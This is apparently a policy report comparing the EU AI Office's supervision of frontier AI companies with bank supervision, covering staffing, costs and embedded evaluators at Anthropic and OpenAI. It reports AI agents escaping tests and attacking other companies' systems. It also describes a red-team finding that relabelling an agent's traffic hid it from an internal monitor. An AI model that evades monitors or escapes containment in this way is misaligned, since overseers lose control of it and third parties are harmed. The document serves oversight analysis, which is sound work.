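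How strongly the exemption applies may depend on which models escaped and whether they were already on the market. It should be weaker for a test on a released model and strongest for a model the company never released, even though that model could do just as much damage outside the laboratory.

Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). A formal case would test that claim. If the Commission lost, the Office could still examine released models but would have much less control over the period when companies first discover what a new model can do.

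### No known evaluation, formal case or fine

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' answers. The Commission had therefore not opened a formal case against either company and could not yet fine them for breaching Article 55.

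The spokesperson's statement covers only these two companies. The Commission has announced no formal case or fine against any other provider of a general-purpose model, and no evaluation under Article 92. It could have begun an evaluation without announcing it, but this work appears to be at an early stage. On 23 November the scientific panel was still discussing the scope of its first work on evaluations. That month Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market.

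The tests by ENISA and the Joint Research Centre do not fill this gap, since nothing public links them to the Article 92 procedure.

### How the record compares with the five tests

The Commission has not described a permanent team for any provider. Virkkunen's remark about close contact over several months suggests that some staff know certain companies well. But the technical work seems to be organised by type of risk, since the contractors' tender and the panel's November discussions both were. An expert on cyberattacks might deal with five companies without getting to know any of them the way an ECB coordinator knows a bank.

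The Office has made some progress in gathering information itself. It chose its own questions in August and October, and it now has channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports it has received through these channels. The Office's most detailed information still seems to come from the providers.

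The AI Office is not known to have run any evaluations of its own, and it has not shown that it can repeat a provider's tests and challenge the results. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre can test some claims about cyberattacks, and the Office is seeking expert advice on embedded evaluations (European Commission's *Call for participants*).

Under the Code, companies must review their safety frameworks at least once a year and write a report for each new systemic-risk model. The AI Office therefore receives documents regularly, but it has published no timetable for examining them. A bank knows by December what its supervisors plan to do the following year, whereas an AI provider may hear from the Office after a release, after an incident or during a dialogue whose schedule is not public.

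**Follow-up until faults are fixed**  
After OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily provided documents, the Office demanded more and asked what the companies had changed. That is a good start, but the Office has yet to show that it will set a deadline for specific repairs and check them.

### An active supervisor or a dependent one?

Supporters of the Office can point out that it sent formal requests to companies on three continents within three weeks of getting the power to do so, during the summer holidays. It also involved independent experts and asked about practices that had not yet led to a known failure.

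The lack of fines is also normal at this stage. The Commission opened its first cases under the Digital Services Act within months of the law's main duties taking effect for large platforms, but none of them led to a fine in the first year, as Christoph notes. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January would roughly match that pace, even though the team behind the earlier cases had more staff and more enforcement experience.

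The August requests fall between the routine questions to every signatory that Christoph had suggested and a reaction to specific failures. The Office asked general safety questions but did not send them to every signatory, and it formally questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents only after voluntary answers had proved inadequate.

The evidence on how the Office obtains information favours its critics. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the July incidents themselves, and outside researchers revealed the RubyGems attack. To find out how many other models had escaped, the Office had to ask the companies that had failed to contain their models.

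Four months is a short time over which to judge a supervisor, and some of this dependence is unavoidable at first because the Act allows a compliance evaluation only after a request for information. The requests may therefore be preparation for more intrusive work. But the Office could also have evaluated a model to investigate systemic risks without waiting for written answers, and the July incidents seem to have given it a good reason to do so.

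So far, the AI Office's work looks more like document review than continuous supervision, although the Office has been quick to ask for more documents when the first ones were inadequate. Its response to the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic will be more informative than the number of requests it sends. If it finds the replies incomplete, it will have met the condition for evaluating the two companies' models for compliance.

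## Examiners stationed inside banks and AI companies

US authorities place some of their examiners inside large banks for years at a time, and two AI companies have now given outside evaluators a similar position. These evaluators could ease the AI Office's shortage of technical staff if their findings reached the Office. Unlike bank examiners, they come from private organisations and can stay only as long as the company agrees.

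### Resident examiners in large US banks

Two of the agencies that supervise the largest US banks have large teams on the premises: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the regional Reserve Banks. In May 2012, when JPMorgan Chase announced heavy trading losses, about 70 OCC staff and 40 people from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) worked inside the bank, according to press reports at the time.

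Resident examiners read the reports that the bank's managers use and meet its risk managers and auditors. OCC examiners may look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They answer to an examiner in charge, who reports to the OCC's large-bank division and normally leaves the post after about five years. A Reserve Bank's examiners answer to the Reserve Bank's senior officials. For the largest banks, a Federal Reserve-wide committee has coordinated the main decisions since 2010.

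The OCC lives on fees from the banks it supervises, but it hires the examiners, sets their pay and decides where they work.

Examiners stationed inside a bank can still miss a great deal. JPMorgan eventually lost more than $6 billion through its chief investment office, where neither agency had stationed anyone.

### Did the examiners grow too close to the banks?

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what the New York Fed's supervisors should learn from the financial crisis. Employees told Beim that supervisors deferred too much to banks and that colleagues were afraid to speak up. One said they had seen the "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job, meaning that examiners had started to see things the bank's way. Examiners who need a bank's goodwill to get quick answers have a reason not to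 antagonise it.

Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak their minds. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, seemed to fit that description when she joined the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in September 2014.

In one recording, the head of the team called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The team questioned Goldman about the deal but did not block it. Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked a proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said her superiors pressed her to soften that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months.

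The New York Fed rejected her account and said it had fired her for poor performance. Courts dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whether the team had been too lenient with Goldman.

At a Senate hearing in November 2014, Dudley defended his bank supervisors. The Federal Reserve Board had just announced a review of whether examiners' dissenting views reached decision-makers.

In another case that year, Goldman hired a former New York Fed examiner, who then obtained confidential supervisory documents from an ex-colleague. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. US law already barred certain senior examiners, for one year after leaving, from taking paid work at a bank they had supervised. In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended that ban to more of its staff.

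Beim's internal report for the New York Fed is stronger evidence of capture than Segarra's recordings, because he interviewed many employees and the Fed had no plans to publish it. But the employees were explaining a disaster in hindsight. Segarra's recordings cover one team for a few months, and she chose what to record.

Neither source shows how much of the problem came from stationing examiners inside the bank. Beim described a culture of caution throughout the New York Fed's supervision, and EU auditors found the ECB too lenient with weak banks even though its teams work mostly from their own offices. The Federal Reserve study of supervisory hours suggests that closeness to a bank does not cancel out the benefits of supervision.

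US practice has since moved somewhat away from stationing examiners permanently in banks. Foreign supervisors who reviewed the OCC in 2013 questioned whether its examiners should be based there at all, and the pandemic forced examiners to work remotely from March 2020. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation, which affects what they examine more than where they work.

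### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and cited bank supervision as a precedent. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access.

Anthropic gave METR's six-person team company equipment and a place to work (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

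Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and tell the public their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, one of the victims of the summer's AI attacks.

In a small trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found flaws. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), one flaw was that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single software setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitor.

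METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider testing the finished model through its public interface could not have found it. Anthropic did not know about it either, so the company could not have described it in a safety document.

The first large report under the new arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings.

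These terms are better than those METR has accepted elsewhere. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of the evaluation before publication, as METR (2026) disclosed in it.

But deeper access seems to have come with heavier redaction. In an earlier exercise, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. The public now has to take more of METR's reasoning on trust. The contrast does not prove that Anthropic became more secretive, because the two reports covered different subjects and research methods are especially sensitive.

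### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Amodei with a similar pledge on 12 September. In mid-November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a specific assessment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes all four choices but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

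In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research lab Transluce similarly says that the access in its own pilot is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

The published terms are clearest for three of the arrangements:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
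| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Close to that of the internal risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Publication | Own reports, no company veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
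| Redaction | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR's first assignment at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies what happens inside models and will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

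Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. One limit is that Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

A bank examiner can start an inquiry from an unguarded remark in a corridor. Apollo's team can presumably follow up on such a remark too, but only within the scope that OpenAI has agreed to.

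The OpenAI assessments could still be useful. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Six weeks may be enough for Transluce to notice if OpenAI's own tests for deception are poor. Transluce also expects to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, although it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

### What the AI Office wants to know

On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 online workshop on embedded evaluations. The European Commission defines these as assessments in which qualified outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. METR's work at Anthropic meets that definition, but a six-week pilot with selected access probably does not.

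The questions for the workshop include:

- **Qualifications:** what embedded evaluators need beyond the requirements for other external evaluators, how to count confidential work as experience, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office could grade them;
- **Access:** whether they should see internal-only models, training data, monitoring systems and incident records, and for how long;
- **Transparency:** what they may publish, on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a report, and how the report should show that something is missing.

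The workshop may also discuss rotating individual evaluators and making them wait before joining a company they have assessed. US bank supervisors use both measures against regulatory capture.

The Commission's list, which is only illustrative, omits the questions of who should pay the evaluators and whether the AI Office should receive the full report when the public gets a redacted one. For a regulator short of staff, access to the full report may matter more than the rules on publication.

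The call cites a white paper from the research organisation GovAI, by Charnock and colleagues, as an example of the approach. One author works at Pour Demain, the think tank that wants 160 staff for the AI Office.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments of at least three subjects: how a company monitors its internal AI agents, how it restricts what those agents can do, and whether its models are aligned. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would get any further information they asked for unless the company had a specific reason to refuse. Serious problems would go to the company's board first, and eventually to a government body if the company failed to deal with them.

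They concede that companies take a risk by letting evaluators in. An evaluator may overhear trade secrets, or find something that a court later orders the evaluator to hand over. A US court, for instance, made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as embedding is voluntary, companies can avoid these risks by refusing it, so careful companies may end up worse off than careless ones.

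The safeguards in the paper include supervised workspaces, company-managed devices, confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before evaluators can work for a competitor. The paper also mentions that a contract could let a company withdraw before the findings are published. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but a supervisor could hardly rely on an assessment that the company can cancel when the results are bad.

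### Who controls the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluator. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see secret material. ECB inspectors sign confidentiality agreements too, but the ECB chooses the inspectors.

Payment by the audited company seems to be a smaller problem here than in ordinary commercial auditing. Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR raises its own funding, and announced commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is several times what the AI Office's two enforcement units probably cost in a year, though METR may spend it over a longer period. AI companies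 also provide METR with access and tokens, the units of text by which they meter model use.

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on its goodwill. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges doubts that an accountant with such ties could audit a company.

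That essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, which answer part of the criticism because they give Anthropic no veto. METR can publish an unfavourable conclusion, and a company that then threw out its evaluators would attract a lot of attention. But Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement or become slower to grant extra access. METR therefore has the same reason to stay on good terms with its host as the New York Fed's examiners had, although those examiners kept their jobs and legal powers when they annoyed a bank.

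METR says it also provides technical assistance to the European AI Office. This could help the Office learn what good access looks like. But METR is a small organisation that depends on the regulated companies for access, so the Office would need to know about any agreement that limits what METR can tell it.

Embedding examiners does not solve the shortage of experts either. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified to do this work and that they may have to take staff away from other research. A non-profit need not follow the EU's pay scales and nationality rules, so it may recruit people the AI Office can't, but its hiring also leaves fewer candidates for the Office.

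Even with enough skilled staff, AI evaluators would lack an agreed standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. A bank examiner can compare a loan file with accounting rules, but an evaluator embedded in an AI company often has to invent the test and then persuade others that it was a good one, which is hard when the company has redacted the evidence.

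### Do the findings reach the regulator?

Transluce's unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the published arrangements do not give the AI Office a copy. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, and Transluce can take complaints to it directly, but the committee is still part of the organisation under assessment.

A bank's resident examiners publish very little about an individual bank, and the details of their examinations are confidential by law. But the agency that employs them sees everything they find and can order the bank to act. METR can inform the public but can't order Anthropic to do anything.

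The AI Office may be able to get the full reports through a request for information under Article 91. OpenAI receives Transluce's report before publication, and Anthropic has to read METR's text to decide what to redact, so the Office could probably require either company to hand over the complete version, at least where it bears on the company's duties under Article 55. The Office could then use several experts' work without hiring them.

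That would also test whether the redactions were justified. If Anthropic removed a graph because it would help competitors, it could still show the graph to a regulator that must keep business secrets confidential.

The drawback is that companies may become more careful about what they let evaluators see or write down. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies and evaluators agree in advance how to handle demands for disclosure. The AI Office could also make its intentions clear then, so that no company accepts an evaluator believing that regulators will never see the results.

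### Could the AI Act require embedded evaluators?

The Code of Practice already requires signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, with some exceptions. It does not require these evaluators to work inside the company. A future version could add that requirement, but companies could respond by leaving the Code.

Article 92 offers a firmer basis, since it already allows outside experts and employee-level access. The Commission could use it for an assessment lasting several months, with evaluators who answer to the AI Office. But the Commission has to justify each request separately, so Article 92 would be a poor basis for a permanent team. It also gives the Commission no right to enter offices, sit in on meetings or talk to the relevant engineers.

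A third route is for a provider to offer embedded evaluators as a binding commitment, so that it could no longer end the arrangement at will. OpenAI and Anthropic might have a reason to do this if the Commission opens formal investigations into their escaped models.

It is unclear how far the AI Act covers research and testing before a model's release, which is a problem for all three routes. Charnock and colleagues focus on the risks from companies' internal use of AI, where embedded access is most useful and the Act's coverage is least certain.

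Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act to require a permanent outside presence at every provider. Illinois's frontier AI law takes the more conventional approach of requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, though each company still selects its own.

### Hungary's proposal and the staff it would take

Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. On 1 December, Hungarian minister Zoltán Tanács also called for an international agreement on the safe development of AI (Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*).

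If the EU employed these teams, they would resemble resident bank examiners much more than METR does. The public would pay them, the company could not dismiss them, and their findings would go straight to the regulator. Martino Lena objects that access is only a first step, because companies would still decide for themselves what counts as safe enough.

Finding qualified staff is the larger practical problem. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in an October interview that good testing needs highly skilled specialists, experience and enough time, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026).

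A rough staffing estimate can start from METR's team of six at Anthropic. The AI Office could place a team that size at each of five or ten providers, with one lawyer, manager or technical reviewer in Brussels for every three people on site. A more ambitious version would have a separate team of six for each of GovAI's three subjects, or 18 people per provider.

| Providers | On site at each | Total on site | In Brussels | All staff | Yearly cost |
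|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 10 | 40 | €5.1–9.5 million |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 20 | 80 | €10.1–19.0 million |
| 10 | 18 | 180 | 60 | 240 | €30.4–57.0 million |

The lower cost figures are again based on the Commission's 2025 average for contract staff, about €127,000, and the higher ones on its average for officials, about €238,000. Postings to California would cost more, and the figures exclude computing power and secure equipment.

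Even the smallest version would need 40 people, as many as the whole AI Safety unit has now. They would have no time for the unit's other work, such as reading model reports from companies without a resident team. If evaluators also rotated every three years, the Office would have to replace or reassign 20 of the 60 people in the middle version each year, and each newcomer would need time to learn a company's systems.

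The teams would also need permission to be there, because the AI Act's inspection power would not get them into a laboratory in California. A company could invite an EU team, but the US government might object to foreign officials seeing how the country's leading AI models work.

Temporary visits would need fewer staff. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years. One such assessment a year at each of ten providers would take 20 person-years. If a team could manage two a year, with time between them for preparation, reports and leave, the Office would need five teams, or 30 people. Another ten staff in Brussels would again bring the total to 40.

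Charnock and colleagues accept periodic visits only as an interim solution, with extra investigations after serious incidents. A company's systems can change a great deal between visits. Still, the AI Office could start with one or two teams and fill some places with outside experts appointed under Article 92. The roughly 40 posts due in 2027 would in theory be enough for the full programme, but they seem to be meant for other work.

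## Staff and money per institution, side by side

The AI Office's two enforcement units have roughly five to nine people for each provider of systemic-risk models. The ECB has about 13 to 15 of its own staff for each significant bank, and perhaps 35 including staff from national supervisors. It also spends about three to ten times as much per institution. The AI Office's ratios are rough, mainly because the Commission does not seem to have published how many providers it supervises.

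### How many providers and models there are

Article 52 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. No such list appears to be public. The Commission presumably knows how many models and providers qualify. According to its page on Article 52, a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the legal condition for systemic risk. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions only a "small number" of providers.

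Outside estimates rely on computing power. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers can contest the presumption.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) put the number of providers above this threshold at 11 worldwide. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists 33 such models from 12 developers, using data from mid-2025. It could not rule out another 22 models. Both counts are now old, and some of these developers may not offer their models in the EU.

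The Code's list of signatories helps narrow the range. Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Seven of these 22 seem likely to have systemic-risk models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Meta, which did not sign, brings the count to eight. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed. If these seven are more than half of them, there are at most 13 in total.

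The calculations below use a range of 8 to 15 providers, with 11 as the middle estimate. The upper end allows for newcomers and for mistakes about who has signed.

The number of models is even less certain. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives about 30 publicly available models above the threshold in April 2025 and a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028. If the number grew steadily between those dates, by about 59% a year, there would be roughly 65 models at the end of 2026. The forecast's 90% range of 103 to 306 models in 2028 would put the end-of-2026 figure between about 53 and 86. Some of these models may not fall under the AI Act.

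An estimate of 30 to 60 providers of general-purpose models of all kinds seems reasonable. The best starting point is the August requests about copyright, which went to more than 30 companies. The total must be higher, because companies that had already published their training-data summaries and answered informal questions would not have received a request. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* covers 59 summaries, published or missing, but one company can owe several.

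### The main comparison

The AI Office's headcounts and the ECB's spending are published figures. The other staff numbers, the AI Office's costs and the numbers of providers it supervises are estimates.

| | Staff | Institutions | Staff per institution | Yearly cost | Cost per institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety unit | 40 | 8–15 | 2.7–5.0 | €5.1–9.5 million | €0.3–1.2 million |
| Both enforcement units | 71 | 8–15 | 4.7–8.9 | €9.0–16.9 million | €0.6–2.1 million |
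| Both units with the 2027 posts | 111 | 8–15 | 7.4–13.9 | €14.1–21.9 million | €0.9–2.7 million |
| Both units, all general-purpose providers | 71 | 30–60 | 1.2–2.4 | €9.0–16.9 million | €0.2–0.6 million |
| ECB, own staff | 1,420–1,700 | 113 | 13–15 | €659.0 million | €5.8 million |
| ECB with national staff | about 4,000 | 113 | about 35 | unknown | more than €5.8 million |

With the middle estimate of 11 providers, the AI Office's three staff ratios are:

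- **AI Safety unit:** 40 ÷ 11 = 3.6 people per provider;
- **both enforcement units:** 71 ÷ 11 = 6.5;
- **with the posts expected in 2027:** (71 + 40) ÷ 11 = 10.1.

The last ratio flatters the Office, because the Commission seems to have requested the new posts for supervising AI products and running the sandbox.

The cost estimates are the number of staff multiplied by the Commission's 2025 average for contract staff (lower figure) or officials (higher figure). In the 2027 row, all the new posts are assumed to go to contract staff. For the two existing units, the lowest cost per provider is €9.0 million ÷ 15 = €0.6 million, and the highest is €16.9 million ÷ 8 = €2.1 million.

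These sums leave out the Office's contractors, whereas the ECB's spending includes consultants. If the Office spent its €9.08 million tender evenly over three years, that would add about €3 million a year, or €0.2 million to €0.4 million per provider, and narrow the gap only slightly.

The ratio that counts both ECB and national staff is the least reliable number in the table. About 6,500 people used the supervisors' shared information platform in early 2023. Subtracting roughly 1,500 ECB staff leaves 5,000 people, mostly at national supervisors. If half of them worked on significant banks, which is a guess, the total would be 1,500 + 2,500 = 4,000, or 35 per bank. Even if all 6,500 did, there would be no more than 58 per bank.

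The AI Office looks much less understaffed compared with the ECB when staff are counted per supervised institution. The ECB has at least 20 times as many supervisory staff in total as the AI Office's two enforcement units, but only about twice as many per institution, assuming there are 11 providers and excluding national staff.

But Google and OpenAI are better compared with a large bank than with an average one. The Federal Reserve approved 20 posts to supervise Silicon Valley Bank, which was far from the largest US bank. METR has six people inside Anthropic, about as many as the two enforcement units have for an average provider.

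### What supervision costs compared with the companies' spending

The ECB's fees equal 0.19% of significant banks' administrative expenses and depreciation. For a hypothetical AI developer with yearly costs of €20 billion, the same percentage would be:

€20 billion × 0.0019 = €38 million

This single payment would be more than twice the highest cost estimate for the AI Office's two enforcement units. At the same rate, a single developer with yearly costs of €4.7 billion to €8.9 billion could fund both units.

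The example shows how small the AI Office is compared with the industry, but it would be a poor way to set a fee. The ECB charges banks what their supervision costs, and the 0.19% is a result of that rather than a target.

The two kinds of spending also differ, since banks' administrative expenses exclude interest paid to depositors, while a large part of an AI developer's costs may be for chips and electricity. A developer that buys twice as many chips does not necessarily need twice as much supervision. The €20 billion would also cover everything the company does worldwide, whereas the AI Office checks only how the company meets its duties for its models.

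Developers' spending is growing much faster than any supervisor's budget. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that investment in the hardware for the largest training run had been roughly tripling each year. Clusters then under construction cost around $10 billion, and if the trend continued, the largest would cost $200 billion by 2030. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion. The ECB's spending on supervision, by comparison, rose by 19% in four years.

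### How many new models the staff would have to follow

At the estimated growth rate of 59% a year, the number of models above the threshold would rise from about 65 at the end of 2026 to 103 at the end of 2027. That would be about 38 new models in 2027, followed by another 62 in 2028. If all 38 reached the EU market, the AI Safety unit's 40 people would have about one person-year for each, with no time left for older models or other duties.

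The real number could be lower because some of the models will never reach the EU. It could also be higher because Epoch AI generally counts a base model and its later versions once, and a new version with better hacking abilities could need fresh tests.

Banks change more slowly than frontier AI, and the number of significant banks has stayed almost the same since 2021. Their risks change from year to year, but a Joint Supervisory Team usually has the same bank and much of the same business to examine at its next review.

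The Commission could reduce the AI Office's caseload by raising the computing threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update because the threshold reflects the technology of 2023. The Commission had not committed to updating it, although tens of models were expected to exceed it within months.

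Raising the threshold tenfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, would roughly halve the current number of models above it. Epoch AI's median projection is around 30 notable models above the higher threshold by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028, more than the 65 or so estimated above the lower threshold today. The change would therefore keep the number below today's level for about two years at most.

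### Why AI supervision might need fewer people

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic developed 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, so a team that knew these three companies well could cover more than half of the models. Models from the same company often share safeguards and testing methods, so the second review should take less time than the first.

AI supervision covers a narrower set of duties than bank supervision. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the safety chapter of the Code mainly addresses the four duties in Article 55. Some of the ECB's work, such as checking the suitability of directors, has no equivalent in AI.

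The Code also requires providers to organise their own controls. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. If these controls work, the AI Office can spend more time checking them and less time repeating the work. The ECB's model investigations give some reason for caution, though, since banks' own controls miss many severe faults.

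METR and other outside evaluators already do some of the technical work without taking up posts at the Commission. This helps the AI Office if it can see their full findings.

Every question a supervisor asks takes up the time of company staff who could be working on safety, and slow reviews could delay useful products. To simplify its supervision, the ECB cut the number of data points it collects on business models and capital, and made its staff justify new requests more carefully. The AI Office could avoid a similar burden from the start.

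Software may also save some time. ECB supervisors have a text analysis platform that uses large language models to summarise documents and find information, as well as AI assistants for reviewing documents. The AI Office could use similar tools to compare model reports. But even a perfect summary omits whatever the provider left out of the report, so the time saved would be most valuable if staff spent it on testing.

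### Why it might need more

The strongest argument for more staff is that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify that a provider has met such a limit. The ECB can order a bank to hold capital equal to a set percentage of its risk exposure and then calculate whether it does, whereas the AI Office has to discuss with each provider what "safe" means and, as Martino Lena notes, when the provider may stop testing.

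Even the organisational rules are unsettled. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code, the Commission published a study on risk responsibilities whose main question was how to interpret one of the Code's commitments. The Office has to spend time on each unclear commitment with every provider, at least until it has handled enough cases to have a standard answer.

Bank supervisors also receive standardised data from more than a hundred banks, so they know what each number is meant to measure and what is normal. The AI Office oversees about a dozen providers, which often test their models in different ways, so an unusual result is harder to recognise.

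Bank supervisors can also learn from past failures. After the bank failures of 2023, the ECB led work on a review of research into what makes supervision effective, for the international committee that sets banking standards. Researchers could draw on decades of failed banks. In AI, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes OpenAI's July incident as the first documented case of an agent escaping a test and attacking another company's production systems. AI supervisors can't yet learn from such cases which warning signs usually come first.

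The AI Office also lacks national teams like those that may more than double the ECB's staff. National authorities have been slow to prepare even for their own part of the AI Act. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point, according to 高. National authorities would have few people to lend for model evaluations anyway.

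### Companies or tests?

How much these arguments matter depends on how staff spend their time. The amount of work involved in meetings, safety frameworks and incident follow-up depends mostly on the number of companies. The argument that there are few companies to supervise is therefore convincing for this work, and six or seven people per provider could achieve a lot if they had no other duties.

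Testing depends more on the number of models and risks. Suppose two people need three weeks to check one new model for one kind of risk, or six person-weeks. Four kinds of risk and 38 new models would require:

4 × 38 × 6 = 912 person-weeks

At 44 working weeks a year, this would take about 21 full-time staff, or just over half the AI Safety unit. If only half of the models reached the EU market, the Office would need about ten. If each of those checks also took twice as long, it would need 21 again. These assumptions are only illustrative, but with 62 new models in 2028 instead of 38, the work would grow by more than 60% even if the number of providers stayed at 11.
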